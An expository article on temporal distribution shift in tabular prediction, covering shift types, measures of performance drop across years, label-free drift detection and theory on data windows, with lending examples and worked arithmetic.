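# Temporal distribution shift in tabular prediction: why a model fit on one year can do worse on the next

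## Tabular prediction and the ways data change between years

Tabular prediction uses past records, stored as rows and columns, to predict one column of new records. Each row is a case, such as a patient, a house or a loan. The columns that describe the case are its features, and the column to predict is the target. When the target is a category (a borrower defaults or repays), the task is classification. When it is a number (a house's price, a courier's arrival time), the task is regression. Banks, insurers, hospitals and delivery companies all make such predictions, using models trained on records older than the cases to be predicted. If the world changes in between, the predictions can get worse. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that estimated flu incidence from internet searches. It did remarkably well in 2008, but in 2013 its estimates were double the true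 incidence.

Temporal distribution shift is any change over time in the joint distribution of features and target, which is how often each combination of feature values and outcome occurs.

A lender might have a table of the loans it made in 2023, with one row per loan. The columns record the borrower's income, debts, credit score and years in the current job, and the loan's size and purpose. The target is whether the borrower defaulted. The lender fits a model to this table and uses it to estimate each 2024 applicant's probability of default. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*, studied a real case of this kind using records from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lending company. They trained on loans from January 2018 to June 2019 and tested on loans from July 2019 to September 2020.

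### Training, validation and test data

Modellers usually divide past records into three parts. They use the training rows to set the model's internal numbers, and the validation rows to choose between versions of the model, for instance by deciding how many trees it should have or when to stop training. They don't use the test rows for either step, so the model's score on those rows is an estimate of how well it will do on new cases.

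The simplest way to pick test rows is at random. If the lender does this with its 2023 table, the training and test sets both contain loans from every month, and the score measures how well the model predicts other loans from 2023. That score also applies to 2024 only if the 2024 applicants could just as well have come from the same pool. The exact condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the training and test rows together would leave their joint distribution unchanged.

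Whether a random split is appropriate depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark study of models for tables, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who have the same transaction data. Alice wants to find fraud among past transactions. A random split suits her because her labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same period. Bob wants to stop fraud in new transactions, so he needs a time-based split, in which every test row is later than every training row. A random split would overestimate how well his model will work. The lender is in Bob's position. For a long time, credit researchers could rarely check for this overestimate because the major public credit datasets had no timestamps, as Qian and colleagues point out.

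Two features of lending make the gap between training data and new applications wider than their dates suggest. First, outcomes arrive late, so in January 2024 the lender cannot yet know how most of its December loans will end. Qian and colleagues had 1,160,066 loans but could use only the 276,685 that borrowers had either repaid or permanently defaulted on. Second, the lender has no outcomes for the people it turned down in 2023, although similar people will apply in 2024. Credit specialists call attempts to estimate these missing outcomes reject inference.

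### The models

Linear models multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results; logistic regression then turns the sum into a probability. These models are easy to inspect, but with one weight per feature they cannot represent that a large loan is risky mainly at low incomes, unless the modeller adds a column for that combination.

Gradient-boosted tree models add up the predictions of many small decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the common implementations. In their standard form, each tree gives the same prediction for every row that reaches the same final branch, so the model treats an applicant who earns more than anyone in the 2023 table like the highest earners in it.

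Neural networks pass the features through layers of adjustable weights. The basic version is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. FT-Transformer uses the attention mechanism also used in language models, and TabM combines several MLPs in one model.

Retrieval-based models keep the training rows, look up the past borrowers most similar to a new applicant, and predict from how those loans turned out. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, place TabR and ModernNCA in this family. These models measure similarity using a neural network's internal representation of each row rather than the raw columns. A close match from years ago may have an outcome that no longer applies, a problem *TabDivER* (2026) calls "retrieval drift".

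Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, are networks pretrained on many tables. The lender supplies the whole 2023 table together with the new applicants, and the network returns predictions without any refitting. To use newer data, the lender supplies a different table.

### Measures of performance

The usual metric for classification is AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. For the lender, the positive cases are defaults. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering. When Qian and colleagues trained on all 18 months of their training period, the AUC on later loans was 0.7237, so a random defaulter outranked a random repayer about 72% of the time. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if the lender halved every predicted probability.

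A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, among applicants to whom it gives a 10% chance of default, about 10 in 100 should default. A lender needs good calibration if it sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities, but not if it only wants to reject the riskiest fifth of applicants.

The standard measure for regression is RMSE, the square root of the mean squared error, which has the same units as the target. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. If a model of losses per loan is off by $100 on three loans and by $700 on a fourth, its average error is $250 but its RMSE is about $361.

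### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write X for the features and Y for the target. The joint distribution then splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) describes who applies, and P(Y|X) describes how likely an applicant with given feature values is to default. Either factor can change between 2023 and 2024.

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the lender starts advertising to people early in their careers, and the share of applicants with less than two years in their job rises from 10% to 30%. In both years, people in that group default 20% of the time and everyone else 8%. The right prediction for each row has not changed, but a model fitted to few rows from that group may predict them poorly.

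As a simple check for a change in P(X), Qian and colleagues trained a classifier to tell, from the features alone, whether a loan came from the training period or the test period. Its AUC was 0.9681, whereas it would have been near 0.5 if the features had not changed. Part of that difference may come from how they built the sample rather than from the applicants. They included only finished loans, so a loan from 2020 could appear only if it had ended early.

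**Label shift** is a change in how often each outcome occurs, P(Y). *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) notes that P(Y) changes only if P(X) or P(Y|X) does. The advertising campaign, for example, raises the overall default rate from 9.2% to 11.6% without making any type of borrower riskier. Many researchers therefore use a stricter definition, a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed, as in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018). In the loan example, this would mean that more people default, but defaulters as a group look the same as before, and so do repayers.

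Take a profile that fits 30% of defaulters and 10% of repayers. If 10% of all borrowers default, Bayes' rule gives a person with that profile a default probability of

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 25%.

If the overall rate doubles to 20%, the same calculation gives 43%. The 2023 model still outputs 25%, so it is now poorly calibrated. But its AUC stays the same, because AUC compares defaulters' scores with repayers' scores, and the distribution of scores within each group has not changed. Lipton and colleagues had medical diagnosis in mind, where diseases cause symptoms and an outbreak changes the number of sick people more than the symptoms they have. In lending, it is mostly the borrower's circumstances that lead to default, so strict label shift is at best an approximation.

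**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X), so the same row now calls for a different prediction. Suppose rents jump in 2024. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and the same debts as before has less left over each month, and the default probability for that row rises from 8% to 12%. More data from 2023 would only give a more precise estimate of the old probability. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) treats this as the hardest kind of shift for any learning method, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how the target depends on the features. The change may affect only some rows. If payments on student debt restart after a pause, the risk changes for applicants with student debt and perhaps for nobody else.

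Covariate and concept shift can be hard to separate, even though their definitions are distinct. Qian and colleagues give rising wages as an example of covariate shift in credit. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (Cai and Ye, 2025) uses nearly the same example for concept shift, because a salary that once counted as "high income" no longer does. Both can be right, because higher wages change P(X), and P(Y|X) changes too if a given salary buys less security than it did.

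Whether a change is concept shift or covariate shift also depends on which columns the table has. Suppose that, among applicants with identical rows, 10% work in an unstable industry and default 40% of the time, while the rest default 5% of the time. The row's default probability is then 8.5%. If the unstable share grows to 30%, the probability rises to 15.5%, although the default rate within each group is unchanged. This is concept shift if the table has no industry column and covariate shift if it does. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, work out the general case, in which a change in an unobserved cause alters P(Y|X) while the process that produces the outcome stays the same. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, suspect that missing columns are why changes in P(Y|X) are so common in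 tables. A loan application, unlike most photographs, leaves out much of the information needed to determine the label.

Several of these changes usually happen together from one year to the next. Liu and colleagues split an XGBoost model's loss of accuracy into a part due to changes in P(X) and a part due to changes in P(Y|X). In US Census data on public health insurance coverage, accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2017, and 13% of that loss came from P(Y|X). On the same task, accuracy fell by 16.5 points between Nebraska and Louisiana, with 62% of the loss from P(Y|X). The loss over time was therefore mostly due to covariate shift, but this is a single pair of years, and most of their other comparisons are between places. Theorists have also begun to study mixtures. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) analyses a form of shift that combines covariate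 and label shift, for both classification and regression.

Terminology varies. In research on data streams, "concept drift" often means any change in P(X, Y). Researchers in that field may call a change in P(Y|X) "real drift" or "class drift", and a change in P(X) alone "virtual drift".

### Trends, seasons and breaks

Shifts also differ in timing. Some are gradual, such as rising wages and prices, or a new kind of card fraud that spreads as customers receive new cards. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024), who present eight industrial datasets in *TabReD*, regard gradual change as normal in business tables. Other shifts are seasonal, such as extra borrowing before the winter holidays. Still others are sudden, such as a market crash or an overnight change in lending rules.

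Webb and colleagues give two measures that help distinguish these patterns. The magnitude of a drift is the distance between the distributions at its start and end. Its path length is the total distance the distribution moves in between. Over twelve months, a purely seasonal pattern has a long path but a magnitude of zero, since one January matches the next. A steady trend has a magnitude close to its path length. Seasonal changes are also more predictable than crashes.

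This limits what a model can learn from one year of data. The lender's 2023 table contains each season only once, so if defaults were higher among December loans, it is unclear from the table alone whether that was a holiday effect or the start of a trend. Shorter windows can miss seasons entirely. One experiment in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) trains weather models only on rows from late spring 2023 and tests them on July, and extra rows from those weeks cannot cover the missing part of the year. Another trains flight-delay models on March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and tests them on 2024. Those ten months cover most of the seasons, but a break in the data separates them from the test year.

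### How this differs from time-series forecasting

Time-series forecasting predicts a series from its own past values, such as next month's total defaults from the totals of previous months. *Beyond IID* distinguishes this predicting *for* the future from predicting *in* the future, which is what the lender does. A forecaster at time t predicts the values up to some horizon t + h using only what is available at t. The lender fits its model at time t but makes each prediction at a later time s, when it has the applicant's row. It has no forecast horizon, only a period until it next refits the model.

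Tabular regression and forecasting lie on a continuum. *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS* (2026) generated artificial targets from two current features plus φ times the target's own previous value. With φ at zero, the task was ordinary tabular regression, and TabPFN-TS, a tabular foundation model adapted to forecasting, did best. As φ grew, the dedicated forecasting model Chronos-2 increasingly outperformed it. *From Tables to Time* (2025) also found that TabPFN-TS does not continue a trend beyond the range of target values in the data it is given.

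## How the drop from year to year is measured

### Raw drop and retraining gain

Suppose the lender's 2023 model has an AUC of 0.80 on held-out loans from 2023 and 0.76 on loans from 2024. The raw drop is 0.04. The lender then fits a fresh model to some of the 2024 loans and tests both models on the rest, where the fresh one scores 0.77 and the old one still 0.76. The retraining gain is therefore only 0.01. The two figures are related as follows:

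raw drop = (old model on 2023 − fresh model on 2024) + retraining gain

0.04 = 0.03 + 0.01

The 0.03 arises because 2024 was harder to predict, even for a model trained on it. This can happen without concept shift. For example, if the lender stops taking applications from people with very low credit scores, the remaining applicants are more alike, and any model will rank them less accurately.

The reverse can also happen. If the old model's AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.82 but a fresh model would reach 0.85, the raw drop is −0.02 and the retraining gain is 0.03. A lender that only tracked its old model would see no reason to replace it. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, found a similar pattern with text, where some models held up well in later years but newer training data still improved performance on every task.

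Researchers choose between these measures depending on their question. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) want to know when a model needs updating, so *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* defines temporal shift as a positive retraining gain. They prefer this to comparing the two years' distributions directly, because data with more than 15,000 features has too few similar rows to estimate P(Y|X). Agarwal and Nenkova point out that this choice is limited because a single test period cannot show whether a model has got worse over time.

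*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) expresses the retraining gain as a percentage. Its models predict suicide attempts from medical records, and its "aging effect" is the relative loss in AUC from using a model trained some years earlier instead of one trained in the target year. For the lender, that would be 0.01/0.77, or about 1.3%.

The two measures also gave different results in a study of fraud detection, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026). The study uses F1, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are fraud) with recall (the share of fraud cases that the model flags). An unchanged model's F1 fell from 0.27 in the first of four time windows to 0.20 in the last, where the best retrained model reached only 0.22. F1 fell most steeply when the fraud rate dropped from 3.49% to 3.13%, a change that by itself would lower precision by at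 most about 11%.

### The gap between random and time-based splits

A third comparison needs no model from a second year. The lender pools its 2023 and 2024 loans and splits them twice, once at random and once by date. The gap between the two test scores is how much a random split overstates the model's performance on later loans. TabReD (Rubachev et al.) makes this kind of comparison.

The gap usually differs from both of the other measures. A random split puts 2024 loans in the training set, which helps in the same way as retraining, but it also puts loans from 2023, the easier year, in the test set. If the model scores 0.80 on the 2023 half of the test set and 0.77 on the 2024 half, its overall AUC is roughly 0.785. The time-based split gives 0.76, so the gap is about 0.025, although retraining gains only 0.01. Testing both models on the same 2024 rows removes the difference in difficulty.

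### Tables of training years against test years

With more than two years of data, researchers can train one model per year and test each of them on several years. An invented table for the lender might look like this:

| Test year | Trained on 2022 | Trained on 2023 | Trained on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.79 | | |
| 2023 | 0.78 | 0.80 | |
| 2024 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Each column gives one model's results across test years, so raw drops are differences down a column and retraining gains are differences along a row. The diagonal, where training and test years match, roughly shows how predictable each year was.

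Agarwal and Nenkova summarize such a table with two averages. Their deterioration score averages the changes down the columns, and their adaptation score averages those along the rows. They leave out the diagonal because their smallest dataset has only 2,000 sentences per year and they could not spare any for a same-year test.

*Drift Happens* (2026), which tests image classifiers on yearbook photographs, averages accuracy by training lag instead. If M(i, j) is the accuracy of a model trained up to period i and tested on period j, the "forgetting curve" at lag ℓ is the average of M(i, i + ℓ) over all training periods i. This is meant to separate the effect of elapsed time from the difficulty of any one period, but it works less well in a small table. For the lender, the average AUC falls by 0.047, from 0.787 at lag zero to 0.74 at lag two. But the only model at lag two was tested on 2024,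 the hardest year, and on the 2024 loans alone, two years of lag lowered AUC by 0.03.

A table can also include test years before the training year. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) found in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* that text models trained on recent data did worse on older data too. The model from the matching period is not always the best. In two of the four fraud windows, a model trained on a different window had the highest F1.

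### Summaries by slope

Luu and colleagues reduce a whole table to one number, the temporal degradation score. They built it for text, but it needs only performance scores and dates, so it works equally well for tables. Let S(s→t) be the performance of a model trained in period s and tested in period t. For each pair, they calculate

D(s→t) = −(S(s→t) − S(t→t)) × sign(s − t)

The sign term makes D negative when an older model does worse than the matching one and positive when a newer model does. If performance falls with distance in both directions, D rises steadily with s. For each test period, a least-squares line is fit to D against s, and the final score is the average of the slopes.

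For the lender's 2024 loans, D is −0.03 for the 2022 model, −0.01 for the 2023 model and 0 for the 2024 model. The slope is 0.015, so each extra year of model age lowers AUC by about 0.015. Because the test period stays fixed, the slope measures the yearly gain from retraining, not the raw drop in AUC from one year to the next. In Luu and colleagues' experiments, the score ranged from 0.26 F1 points per period for predicting the ratings of Yelp reviews to 7.72 for predicting politicians' parties from their tweets.

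A slope does not distinguish a steady loss from a sudden one. Suppose the lender has a model from each year from 2018 to 2024. On the 2024 loans, the models from 2018 to 2021 all score 0.70 and the later ones all score 0.77. The slope is again 0.015, although the 2022 model does as well as the 2024 one. The full formula also averages the absolute values of the slopes, so random ups and downs cannot cancel out, and the resulting score will usually be above zero even if nothing has changed.

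Home Credit, a consumer lender, used a slope in a different way in 2024. It ran a competition on the website Kaggle for models that predict default and stay reliable over time. The organizers scored each week of test data by its Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1, and fitted a line with slope a to the weekly values. As Medina and Kong, in *Home Credit*, set out, the final score was

mean(Gini) + 88 × min(0, a) − 0.5 × std(residuals)

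The middle term penalizes a decline but gives no reward for improvement. The last term penalizes weeks that lie far from the line.

The weight of 88 makes the penalty very large. A model whose Gini falls in a straight line from 0.625 to 0.575 over 51 weeks has a mean of 0.60 and a slope of −0.001, so it scores 0.60 − 0.088 = 0.512. A model with a constant Gini of 0.55 scores higher, at 0.55, although it is worse in every week. The competitor who submitted the first model could raise its score to 0.575 by deliberately worsening its early predictions until every week had a Gini of 0.575.

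*Kaggle Home Credit 暂停评测 & 评分讨论* (Coggle数据科学, 2024) reported that Kaggle had paused scoring after participants described how to gain points by doing worse in the first half of the test period. The organizers promised to extend the deadline and to change the test data so that a model would see only the past, as it would in real use. Participants also proposed other scoring formulas, including the mean Gini minus 0.9 times its standard deviation. The article dates from February, before the contest ended, so it does not show whether the eventual winners gamed the metric.

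### What can distort the comparison

Models trained on more rows tend to do better, so a year can look better to train on just because it has more data. Luu et al. and Agarwal and Nenkova therefore both give each model about the same number of training examples. Adding each new year's data to the old would be closer to what many companies do, but it would mix the benefit of newer data with the benefit of more data.

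Leakage within a year makes the gain from retraining look too large. In Ji and colleagues' insurance data, each patient contributes an average of 34 rows. If the same patient appears in both the training and test rows for 2024, the fresh model can score higher because it was trained on that patient's other rows, an advantage the old model doesn't have. Keeping all of a patient's rows on one side of the split prevents this. Agarwal and Nenkova found that taking validation rows from the test year could also exaggerate the benefit of newer training data.

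Even without leakage, a same-year model is a hypothetical alternative, because the lender cannot train on 2024 outcomes until it has them. The retraining gain is therefore usually larger than the improvement the lender could have achieved at the time.

Some metrics change even when the size of the model's errors stays the same. In regression, R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the target. If a house-price model has an RMSE of $50,000 in both years but the standard deviation of prices falls from $100,000 to $75,000, R² falls from 0.75 to 0.56.

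AUC does not detect a loss of calibration or a change in results at a fixed cut-off. *The connection of the stability of the binary choice model* (2025) compares two credit models, one with a higher Gini and one whose scores have the same distribution every year. If the lender sets its cut-off on past data and the scores of the higher-Gini model then shift, that model may reject no more of the bad borrowers than the stable one. A year-by-year comparison should therefore include calibration, for instance by showing the average predicted probability next to the observed rate.

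The hardest limit to overcome is the number of years of data. *Credit Scores* (2024) tracks the Gini of a conventional US credit score by quarter. The Gini stayed above 0.7 until early 2011, fell to about 0.69 and then slowly recovered to 0.72. Anyone whose data ended at the low point could have mistaken the drop for a lasting decline. A single unusual year can also mislead. Agarwal and Nenkova give the example of Twitter, which raised its character limit in late 2017. Tweets from 2018 are longer and contain more names, so a study that tested only on that year might greatly overstate how much retraining helps in general.

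### Bootstrap and permutation tests

A retraining gain of 0.01 could be due to the particular loans in the test set, and a common way to check is the paired bootstrap. The lender draws a sample of the same size from its 2024 test loans, with replacement, so some loans appear several times and others not at all. It calculates both models' AUC on that sample and records the difference. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. Using the same loans for both models cancels much of the noise, because an unusually difficult sample lowers both scores. The raw drop doesn't have this advantage, since its two scores come from different loans.

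The bootstrap measures uncertainty from the choice of test rows but not from the randomness in training. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, trained mortgage models on loans from a boom and tested them on loans from a crisis. One method of adding features helped or hurt depending on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Another raised AUC by 0.006 to 0.013 on Freddie Mac loans with all five seeds, which is better evidence of a gain than a narrow interval from a single run.

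Permutation tests start from the hypothesis that the two models are equally good on the later data. In the basic version for AUC, the researcher converts each model's scores to ranks, swaps the two models' ranks for a random selection of rows, and recalculates the difference in AUC. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share that give a difference at least as large as the real one. Ji and colleagues use a variation of this test in their scan of insurance claims. Because they test many medical outcomes, they also limit the expected share of false discoveries to 5% and ignore differences of 0.01 or less.

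Agarwal and Nenkova instead test for a general trend by applying a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the sizes and signs of the differences, to all the year-to-year changes in their tables. This comes closer to testing whether models tend to do worse on later data. However, the changes are not independent, because many of them share a model or a test year. No test based on rows from 2023 and 2024 can show how typical that pair of years is.

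### Signals that need no outcomes

All of these comparisons need to know how the later cases turned out, and the lender may wait years for that. In the meantime it can check whether the new applications differ from the old ones. Banks often use the population stability index, or PSI, for this. They divide a feature, or the model's own score, into bins. If p is a bin's share of the old rows and q its share of the new rows, then

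PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

where the sum runs over the bins. Suppose half of the 2023 applicants had an income below $50,000 and half above, and in 2024 the shares are 60% and 40%. The PSI is 0.1 × ln(1.2) + (−0.1) × ln(0.8), or about 0.04. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large change.

The PSI depends on the choice of bins, and it is normally calculated for one column at a time. Suppose that in 2023 all the high earners were homeowners and all the low earners were renters, and that in 2024 the reverse was true. If each group makes up half of the applicants in both years, the PSI is zero for both income and home ownership, although no 2024 applicant has the same combination of the two as any 2023 applicant.

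Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole rows. It is the largest difference between the two periods in the average of any function from a chosen class. In practice, the researcher chooses a kernel k, a measure of similarity between two rows, and calculates

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are random old rows and y and y′ are random new ones. If rows within each period are more similar to each other than to rows from the other period, the result is positive. With a kernel that is 1 for identical rows and 0 otherwise, the change from 50/50 to 60/40 gives 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02. The reversal of income and home ownership gives 0.50 + 0.50 − 0 = 1, which is 50 times as large. For numerical columns, researchers usually choose a kernel that declines smoothly with distance, and the result then depends on how quickly it declines.

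Qian and colleagues trained a classifier to tell old loans from new ones for the same purpose. None of these methods can detect a change in P(Y|X) if the distribution of the features stays the same. They can also give false alarms, for example when the only column that changes is one the model barely uses.

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, tested whether changes in the data correspond to changes in model performance. They predicted which patients would die in hospital, using 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019 in MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. They trained random forests and gradient-boosted trees on each year's admissions and tested every model on every year. Separately, they reduced the 61 features to three dimensions, measured how much the distributions differed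 between years, and grouped similar years.

The data fell into two groups, 2008–2014 and 2015–2019. Grouping the years by the random forests' recall instead gave 2008–2013 and 2014–2019. The likely cause is the hospital's switch from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10 in 2015. Models generally did best when their training and test years were on the same side of the switch. Fisher's exact test gave a P value of .02 or .03 for 23 of the 24 comparisons of data groups with performance groups.

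These P values overstate the evidence. The test treats the 12 years as independent, but neighboring years resemble each other, and there is essentially one break. If the data and the recall scores each had a single break, placed at random in one of the 11 gaps between years, the two breaks would fall within a year of each other about 26% of the time. The database also omits exact dates, so an admission's assigned year can be off by one, though the conclusions held in a repeat analysis with three-year groups. The study is good evidence that a major change in coding is visible in the features and affects the models, but it provides little evidence about whether smaller changes in the features would predict a loss of performance.

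Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, try to detect only the shifts that increase a model's errors. They train a second model to estimate the first model's error on each row, which may be easier than predicting the outcome if the errors are concentrated in certain groups. Using cases with known outcomes, they choose a threshold for the estimated error above which most rows have large actual errors. They then track the share of new rows above the threshold. They raise an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the share of large errors exceeds an upper bound from the original data. The bounds remain valid however often someone checks them. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that rows wrongly marked as having large errors do not become more common.

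They tested the method on Folktables, a set of prediction tasks built from US Census data. For each state and Puerto Rico, they trained a model on 2014 data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied it to the other 50 places in each year from 2014 to 2018. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average estimated error detected 1%, with 19% false alarms. Every test applied the model to a different place, and many also to a different year, so the results do not show how well the method detects changes over time alone.

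The method would also miss some of the most important harmful shifts. If rents rise and applicants with the same feature values become more likely to default, the second model's error estimates stay the same and the method raises no alarm. An alarm also does not mean that retraining will help, because the method defines harm as an increase in the old model's error, which corresponds to the raw drop. In the lender's case, even a perfect detector of harmful shift would respond to the drop of 0.04, of which retraining recovers only 0.01. This matters for systems that retrain whenever a detector finds drift, an approach that *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) tests on heating demand.

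## What theory predicts about drift and old data

### When covariate shift alone does harm

Covariate shift can greatly raise the error of a model that has the wrong form. Suppose that y = x² in every year, without noise, and that x is uniform between 0 and 1 in the training year. The straight line with the smallest mean squared error on those rows is

y = x − 1/6

and its mean squared error is 1/180, or about 0.006. In the next year x is uniform between 1 and 2. The curve has not moved, but the line's mean squared error is now 241/180, or about 1.34. At x = 2, for example, the line gives 1.83 and the true value is 4.

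The best line for the new range is y = 3x − 13/6, and its error is again 1/180. Retraining therefore removes all of the added error, even though there was no concept shift. So a large gain from retraining does not prove that P(Y|X) has changed.

The line fails because it has the wrong form. A quadratic model, a + bx + cx², fit to the first year's rows has no error in either year. Statisticians call a model correctly specified if some choice of its parameters gives the true P(Y|X), and misspecified otherwise.

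With noise in the target, even a correctly specified model predicts less accurately outside its training range, but more data can fix this. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study models fitted by maximum likelihood, which for regression with normal noise is the same as least squares. They show that the excess error is at most proportional, up to a logarithmic factor, to

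Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of training rows, and I_S and I_T are matrices that measure how much a row from the old and the new distribution reveals about the parameters. For the quadratic model, the trace is 3 if x stays between 0 and 1, and 255 if x moves to between 1 and 2. It therefore takes about 85 times as many rows to predict equally well in the new range. For the straight line, no number of rows from the first year would bring the error below 1.34.

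When the model is misspecified, the modeller can give more weight to old rows that resemble the new ones. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) derived the best weight for large samples, which is the density of x in the new data divided by its density in the old. Suppose the old data covered x from 0 to 2 and the new data covered only the upper half. An unweighted line would have an error of 16/180 on the new data. Weighting would remove the old rows with x below 1 and reduce the error to 1/180. This weighting is impossible in the original example because no old row has an x above 1.

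Weighting also has the drawback of making less use of some rows. Ge and colleagues prove that if the model is correctly specified, no method can beat plain maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. They argue that this case is increasingly relevant because large modern models are flexible enough to closely approximate the true relationship.

That argument is weaker for tree models outside the training range. A tree model with many small leaves can follow y = x² almost perfectly between 0 and 1, but it predicts about 1 for every x above 1. Its mean squared error in the second year is about 2.53, nearly twice that of the line. Anyone who compared the two models on a random split of the first year's data would have chosen the trees. If x had instead moved to the upper half of the old range, the trees would have stayed nearly perfect. So a lender that fits a tree model to a large table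 risks little accuracy when the share of a familiar type of applicant rises, but risks more when applicants have incomes or debts beyond any in the table.

### How much history to keep

Under concept shift, it may be better to leave out some of the old rows. The simplest case has no features. Suppose that the mean of the target rises by δ each year, that each year gives n independent observations with variance σ², and that an analyst predicts next year's mean by averaging the last w years. Those years are 1, 2, …, w years before the one to be predicted, or (w + 1)/2 years on average. The prediction is therefore too low by δ(w + 1)/2 on average. The variance of an average of nw observations is σ²/(nw), and adding the squared bias gives

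expected squared error = δ²(w + 1)²/4 + σ²/(nw)

A longer window raises the first term and lowers the second. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the errors are as follows:

| Observations per year | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 4 | w = 10 | Best w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.103 | 0.056 | 0.041 | 0.086 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.077 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.076 | 1 |

If we treat w as continuous and set the derivative to zero, we get w²(w + 1) = 2σ²/(nδ²). When the best window is long, having eight times as many observations per year roughly halves its length. In this example, using only the latest year is best when there are more than 160 observations per year.

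The formula also implies that skipping a refit raises the error proportionally more when each year has more data. With 10,000 observations a year, nearly all of the error comes from drift, and skipping one yearly refit raises it from 0.0026 to 0.0101, almost fourfold. With 10 observations a year and a four-year window, skipping a refit raises the error from 0.041 to 0.056, or 37%. Late outcomes raise the error in the same way. If the lender has to wait two extra years to learn how its loans ended, its newest usable year is three years before the one to be predicted. Drift then contributes at least 9δ², or 0.0225, whatever the window.

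More old data cannot make up for this. An unlimited number of observations from four years before would leave a squared error of (4δ)² = 0.04, the same as 25 observations from the target year. *Time and the Value of Data* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that, for learning a probability distribution by maximum likelihood, even an infinite dataset from a past period is only as useful as a finite number of current rows. The paper also finds that the percentage loss from replacing current data with old data grows with the size of the dataset, so a firm that collects more data per month has more reason to retrain often and discard old rows. In its experiment with Reddit posts, 100 MB of seven-year-old text was as useful as 50 MB of current text for training a model to predict the next word, though tabular data may age faster or slower.

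All this assumes that the changes add up in one direction. If the mean instead takes a random step up or down each year, with a standard deviation of 0.05, some of the steps cancel, and old data stay useful for longer. With 10 observations a year, the best window grows from 4 years to 11. With 100 it grows from 2 years to 4, and with 10,000 it is still one year.

Old data are more useful if the changes are temporary. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, assume that the probability of each small part of the joint distribution varies randomly around a stable long-run average. They weight past periods to minimize the sum of two terms, one for random changes in the distribution and one for the limited number of rows. If rows are scarce, it is best to pool all the data. If rows are plentiful and a fraction φ of each period's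 deviation carries over to the next, the latest period gets a weight of φ and the remaining 1 − φ is spread evenly over all periods, including the latest, because old periods help to estimate the long-run average. A slightly different random process leads to weights that decline exponentially with age. The analysis assumes that the modeller has already accounted for trends and seasons, which is often difficult.

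An analyst can extrapolate a steady trend. Fitting a straight line through the last ten yearly means and extending it by a year gives an expected squared error of about 0.47σ²/n. With 10,000 observations a year, that is 0.00005, compared with 0.0026 for the latest year's average. This works only as long as the trend continues.

Giving older years less weight is a compromise between keeping them and dropping them. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann, 2025) compares several such weighting schemes for decisions like how much stock to order. It assumes a limit on how far each past distribution can be from the next one, measured by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Triangular weights, which fall in a straight line to zero, did better than a fixed window or exponential smoothing in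 a wide range of settings. In the example with 10 observations a year and a steady trend, the best non-negative weights are also triangular. They fall from 32% for the latest year to 1% for the sixth, and give an error of 0.038, compared with 0.041 for a well-chosen window. That improvement is small, and a badly chosen window raises the error by much more.

### Averaging models trained on the same old data

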